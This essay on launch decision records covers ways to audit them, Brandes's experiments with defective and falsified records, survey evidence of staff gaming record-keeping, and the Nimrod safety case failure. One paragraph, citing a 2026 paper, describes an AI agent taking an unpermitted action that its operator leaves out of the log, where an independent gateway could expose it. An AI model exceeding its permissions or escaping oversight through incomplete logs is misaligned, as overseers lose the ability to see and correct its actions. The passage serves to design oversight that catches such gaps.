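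Nobody has measured whether keeping launch records helps or hurts companies in court. A company that usually has good reasons for its launches stands to gain from being able to prove it, while one that habitually overrides warnings has more to fear. The wording matters for both. The entry that records Foster's and Marsh's rival predictions, and the test to settle them, is as candid as writing "security thinks this is reckless", and a court can also see from it what the company did about the objection.

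## Checking a record and recognising how records fail

By the following October, the retailer has 14 launch decision records, and the board asks the finance director whether they are any good. Anyone can confirm in ten minutes that every field is filled in and every record is signed, but the entries can still be unhelpful or untrue.

Brandes separates four properties of a decision record that are easy to confuse.

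| Property | Meaning | How the retailer's first October record could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The required fields are present and filled in, and they don't contradict each other | The scope field is blank |
| Adequacy | A reader can put the record to all four uses: understanding the decision, seeing its limits, repeating it and disputing it | The scope field contains only "pilot" |
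| Fidelity | The account of the decision is true, including the date on which somebody wrote it | Joan Pritchard gave the error rate as her reason but really decided because of a complaint from a director |
| Merits | The decision was right | Staff approval was too weak a safeguard against forged complaints |

General-purpose software can check only a record's conformance. A reader has to judge its adequacy, and checking its fidelity requires evidence from outside the record. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision was wrong, because such a record lets somebody find the mistake.

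### What software can and cannot catch

To see how much a program could detect, Brandes invented three records in a format he designed. They covered the disputed "medical device" label, the advertising photograph and the change to a clinical trial's registry entry. He then made 164 variants, each with one defect, and ran four checks on them. The simplest was schema validation, which confirms that a file has the required parts in the required form. The other three looked for missing fields that a particular kind of decision needs, for empty answers, and for contradictions, such as a rule that relies on evidence the record doesn't list.

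| Defect | Variants | Rejected by schema validation | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field needed for that kind of decision deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts made to conflict | 30 | 0 | 30 |

These figures are not detection rates, because Brandes wrote the format, the records, the defects and the checks. His choices fixed the pattern of results before the program ran, and a different mix of defects would have changed the totals. His individual counterexamples are better evidence, because one is enough to show that a failure is possible. For example, he blanked as much of a record as the schema allowed, including all 19 fields that answer his ten questions, and the record still passed schema validation.

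The five example records distributed with the format passed all four checks, yet they were template text. Their entries on how to challenge a decision were identical, so someone disputing a label would have followed the same vague procedure as someone disputing the admission of a piece of software. A program can detect this only if it compares records instead of reading them one at a time. If the "not established" field has the same wording in all 14 of the retailer's records, somebody has probably been copying it.

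Brandes also falsified a record. In the true version, annotators had split two to one over the medical device label, and a model's suggestion had matched the minority's choice. He rewrote both disagreements as agreement and called the decision unanimous. The false record passed every check and was usable. Somebody would have to compare it with the labelling platform's own log of the votes to expose it.

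*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the general reason. Suppose an AI agent takes two permitted actions and its operator logs both. If the agent had also taken an unpermitted third action and the operator had left it out, the log would be identical, so nobody can tell from the log which happened. Locking the log against later changes doesn't help, because the third action was never in it. A separate gateway that every action must pass through would reveal the missing action, provided that someone other than the operator keeps the gateway's records. For the retailer, the payment provider's statements could do this job.

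A truthful record of a wrong decision is easier to deal with. In another of Brandes's variants, a system applied the rule that flags changes made to a trial's main outcome after enrolment has begun. It wrongly flagged a change made before the trial started, because it read the two dates without comparing them. All four checks passed this record too, but a reader who applies the rule to the dates gets a different answer and can see where to send an objection.

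Brandes concludes from the 25 real content-moderation statements that people who have to fill in a form many times may complete a required field without answering its question. The EU's format has a field for explaining why an item broke a rule. Brandes expected most platforms to answer it fully, but only seven did, and only one did under a stricter reading that required a fact about the particular item. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts it relied on. Another explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the form would upload.

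Platforms rarely used free text to add information that the format does not ask for. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which suggests uncertainty, and another told a host how to resume short lets. None explained how to challenge the decision. That information may be missing only from the public database, since the law requires platforms to include it in the statements they send to users, which Brandes did not see.

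The sample's main weaknesses are that it relies on a language model's coding and that 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day. Brandes also did not test whether readers do better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one. The work is good evidence that a complete record can be useless or false, but it does not show how often real ones are.

### How people change when somebody keeps records

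*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how record-keeping affects the people who have to do it. The researchers used the online platform Prolific to recruit professionals with software experience, screened them for work with algorithmic systems, and surveyed 100 people in 21 countries. Most had no more than five years' experience.

Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. They mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and one had seen colleagues become more careful with customers' order details. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes" to information to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit.

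That is the paper's only direct account of altered records. Chappidi and colleagues also list subtler methods, such as delaying an entry, describing an event sympathetically or falsifying a record, but present these as things people may do. Brandes cites the survey as showing that some respondents described such behaviour, which goes further than the published answers. The survey covered all kinds of records, including usage logs and customer data, so it gives no falsification rate for records of launch decisions.

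The paper's explanation builds on Philip Agre's 1993 description of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Somebody divides the work into units, defines how they fit together, gets staff to work that way and installs the tracking. The organisation then studies the results and adjusts the system. Meanwhile, staff begin to work with the tracking in mind. Chappidi and colleagues call the equivalent process "accountability capture" when the records are meant to hold somebody to account.

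Their example is a company that wants its staff in the office and records when they swipe their badges at the door. Some staff swipe in, have a coffee and go home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which means tracking departures as well. The swipe records were accurate, but they had stopped being a good measure of who was working in the office.

The same could happen to launch reviews. If the retailer praises teams for having few objections on file, product managers will settle objections privately before the meeting. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that some practitioners now have performance targets for documentation, and that these keep them working at a laborious task. But in the survey's worst case, performance targets also led people to alter information. A target based on whether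 a stranger can use the record would be harder to game than one based on how many records are complete, though it would take longer to measure.

Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations consult the people whom the records affect, restrict the use of records for watching staff, and regularly check that the categories still describe the work and serve their purpose. Some respondents also recommended explaining why the organisation needs the information. Nobody has tested whether these measures reduce evasion. Restricting this monitoring looks the most important for launches, because 47% of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If Gill Foster's objections come up in her annual appraisal, she will probably write fewer of them.

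### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before, that was meant to find such dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

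The British military's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, describes the errors in the safety case. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but none was fitted there. It stated that the duct was used only during engine start, whereas crews routinely used it throughout flights. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight.

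All three statements were specific and easy to understand, so they would have passed a check for blank or vague answers. A mechanic who worked on the aircraft could have corrected them in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations let the errors through the approval process. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230, and deliberately did not disclose how many when it handed over its work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod didn't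 read them carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable". Everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes a continuing problem in which safety case authors look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached. They often do this after the design is finished, when the safety case can no longer change it. He recommends stopping after each step of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong, then having an independent reviewer examine the result. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has seen a related fault, in which authors make an unsupported assumption early on and treat it as fact in later chapters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, warns that a large volume of irrelevant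 and incorrect documents can be worse than none.

#### Whether a short record by the deciders avoids this

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls recommending that safety cases be short and renamed "risk cases". He also recommended that the organisation that runs the aircraft write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain it.

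A launch decision record already has some of these features. Pritchard has no excuse for signing two pages without reading them, and no consultant is paid more for a longer record. Nobody can hide unfinished work in a document that short either. If the record has a field for unresolved risks, somebody has to enter "40% of hazards still open" or knowingly leave it out.

The ministry's own team, not the contractor, made the worst single judgement in the Nimrod case. People who make a decision themselves can still assume that a familiar system is safe, and they have more reason than a consultant to defend the decision. A short record also depends heavily on the documents it cites, so Pritchard could sign an honest two-page record that rests on a 300-page test report nobody has opened.

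The people who decide on a launch may also know less about the daily work than the people who do it. Pritchard doesn't work on the approval queue, so she might not know how little time the approvers have for each refund at weekends. One of the approvers should read the draft before she signs it and correct anything that doesn't match how they work.

### Auditing a set of records

In his speech, Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tend to examine process instead of substance. He quoted a witness to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who said auditors "chase paper trails" when they should be checking what happens on the ground. The retailer's finance director can avoid this with six tests. QinetiQ signed off reports it hadn't read, so the director should also list the documents the auditors opened.

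#### Give the record to someone who was absent

The director gives the first October record to a warehouse manager and asks for the four things that Brandes expects of a reader: why staff must approve refunds, what the assistant may do, whether the manager can reach the same decision from the refund log and the rule, and where an objection would go. ONR cites the lack of a usability test before sign-off as a common reason safety cases fail the people who need them, so the retailer could also run a quick version of this test on new records.

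The question about limits works best with concrete proposals, such as a £40 refund for a British customer in February, after the permission has lapsed. The score is the number of the manager's answers that match the decider's. With five yes-or-no proposals, someone who guesses has about a 3% chance of matching all of them.

This test can't detect a false record, because a reader can easily use one that is convincing. A reader who already knows the product may also fill gaps in the record from memory, which is why the director chose someone from the warehouse. The manager may discover that somebody misapplied the rule, but not whether the rule was sensible.

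#### Trace the evidence in both directions

Suppose the 14 records cite 100 pieces of evidence. The director picks 20 at random, finds the originals and counts how many don't support the record author's conclusions. Where possible, the originals should come from someone the decider doesn't control. For the refund figures, this means using the payment provider's statements rather than a spreadsheet from the operations manager.

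If ten of the 100 citations are wrong, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 36%, so a clean sample does not rule out a few bad citations. The director should therefore always check the evidence that a decision depended on most, in addition to the random sample.

Tracing citations also misses anything the author left out. To look for omissions, the director can start from a source outside the records, for instance by taking ten tests from the supplier's invoices and checking whether the relevant records mention them. This would still miss a test that somebody ran informally and never invoiced.

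#### Compare the timestamps

One of Brandes's checks flags any record created before the decision or more than 24 hours after it. The retailer's team drafts some fields before the meeting, so the director instead compares the time the decider signed with the time the assistant gained its new permission, and counts how many signatures came after the permission was granted.

A date typed into a record may be wrong, so the director should check the document system's history and the payment system's settings instead. Even careful people lose track of dates. Brandes amended his study's protocol twice during sampling and had to work out when he had done so from the dates on the files. A prompt signature doesn't show that the reasons are true, though, since someone who signed an unedited template within a minute would do very well on this test.

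#### Count the overdue conditions

The director checks whether each condition has the promised evidence, and counts the conditions that are past their original due date without it. Conditions with no due date need a separate count, because they can never become overdue. If the retailer has 30 conditions, with two overdue and nine undated, reporting only "two overdue" would be misleading. ONR has found safety cases in which authors deferred problems to an action plan with uncertain dates, when they should have solved them first.

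Teams can keep the count low by setting easy conditions. They can also reword hard ones after approval, so the director should compare the current wording with the signed version. The count also gives equal weight to a late training session and a late security test. A team may meet a condition on time with a report that nobody reads, as happened at BAE, so it helps to ask the owner what changed as a result.

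#### Interview a dissenter

The director talks to Foster without Pritchard or David Marsh in the room. The director asks her whether the record states her objection as she would put it, what happened to the test she and Marsh agreed on, and whether anyone else shared her doubts but kept quiet. The last question may lead to people whom no document mentions. The director can then count how many dissenters accept the record's account of their objection and how many of the promised tests took place.

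Foster's memory is as fallible as anyone's, particularly if something has since gone wrong, so the director should check her answers against emails from the time. People who left the company or never spoke up will be missing. If none of the 14 records contains a dissent, either everyone agreed or people were afraid to object. The director should then ask staff who work with the assistant every day what they would have told the review.

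#### Count the questions that come back

Finally, the director reads the notes from the year's reviews and marks each question that was already settled in an earlier record. Raising a question again is legitimate if there is a new fact, a mistake in the earlier reasoning or a reopening trigger. The rest are repeats. Two people should classify the questions separately, because a chair who wants shorter meetings will tend to count legitimate questions as repeats.

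A fall in a small count may be due to chance. If the retailer had six repeats last year and three this year, the records may have helped. But if repeats occur independently at an unchanged average of six a year, a year with three or fewer will still happen about 15% of the time. The count also leaves out arguments that people have by email or over lunch. A fall can even be a bad sign, if staff have stopped raising a question because somebody always cites the old record in reply. The director can ask recent joiners whether there is anything about the assistant they wanted to question but didn't.
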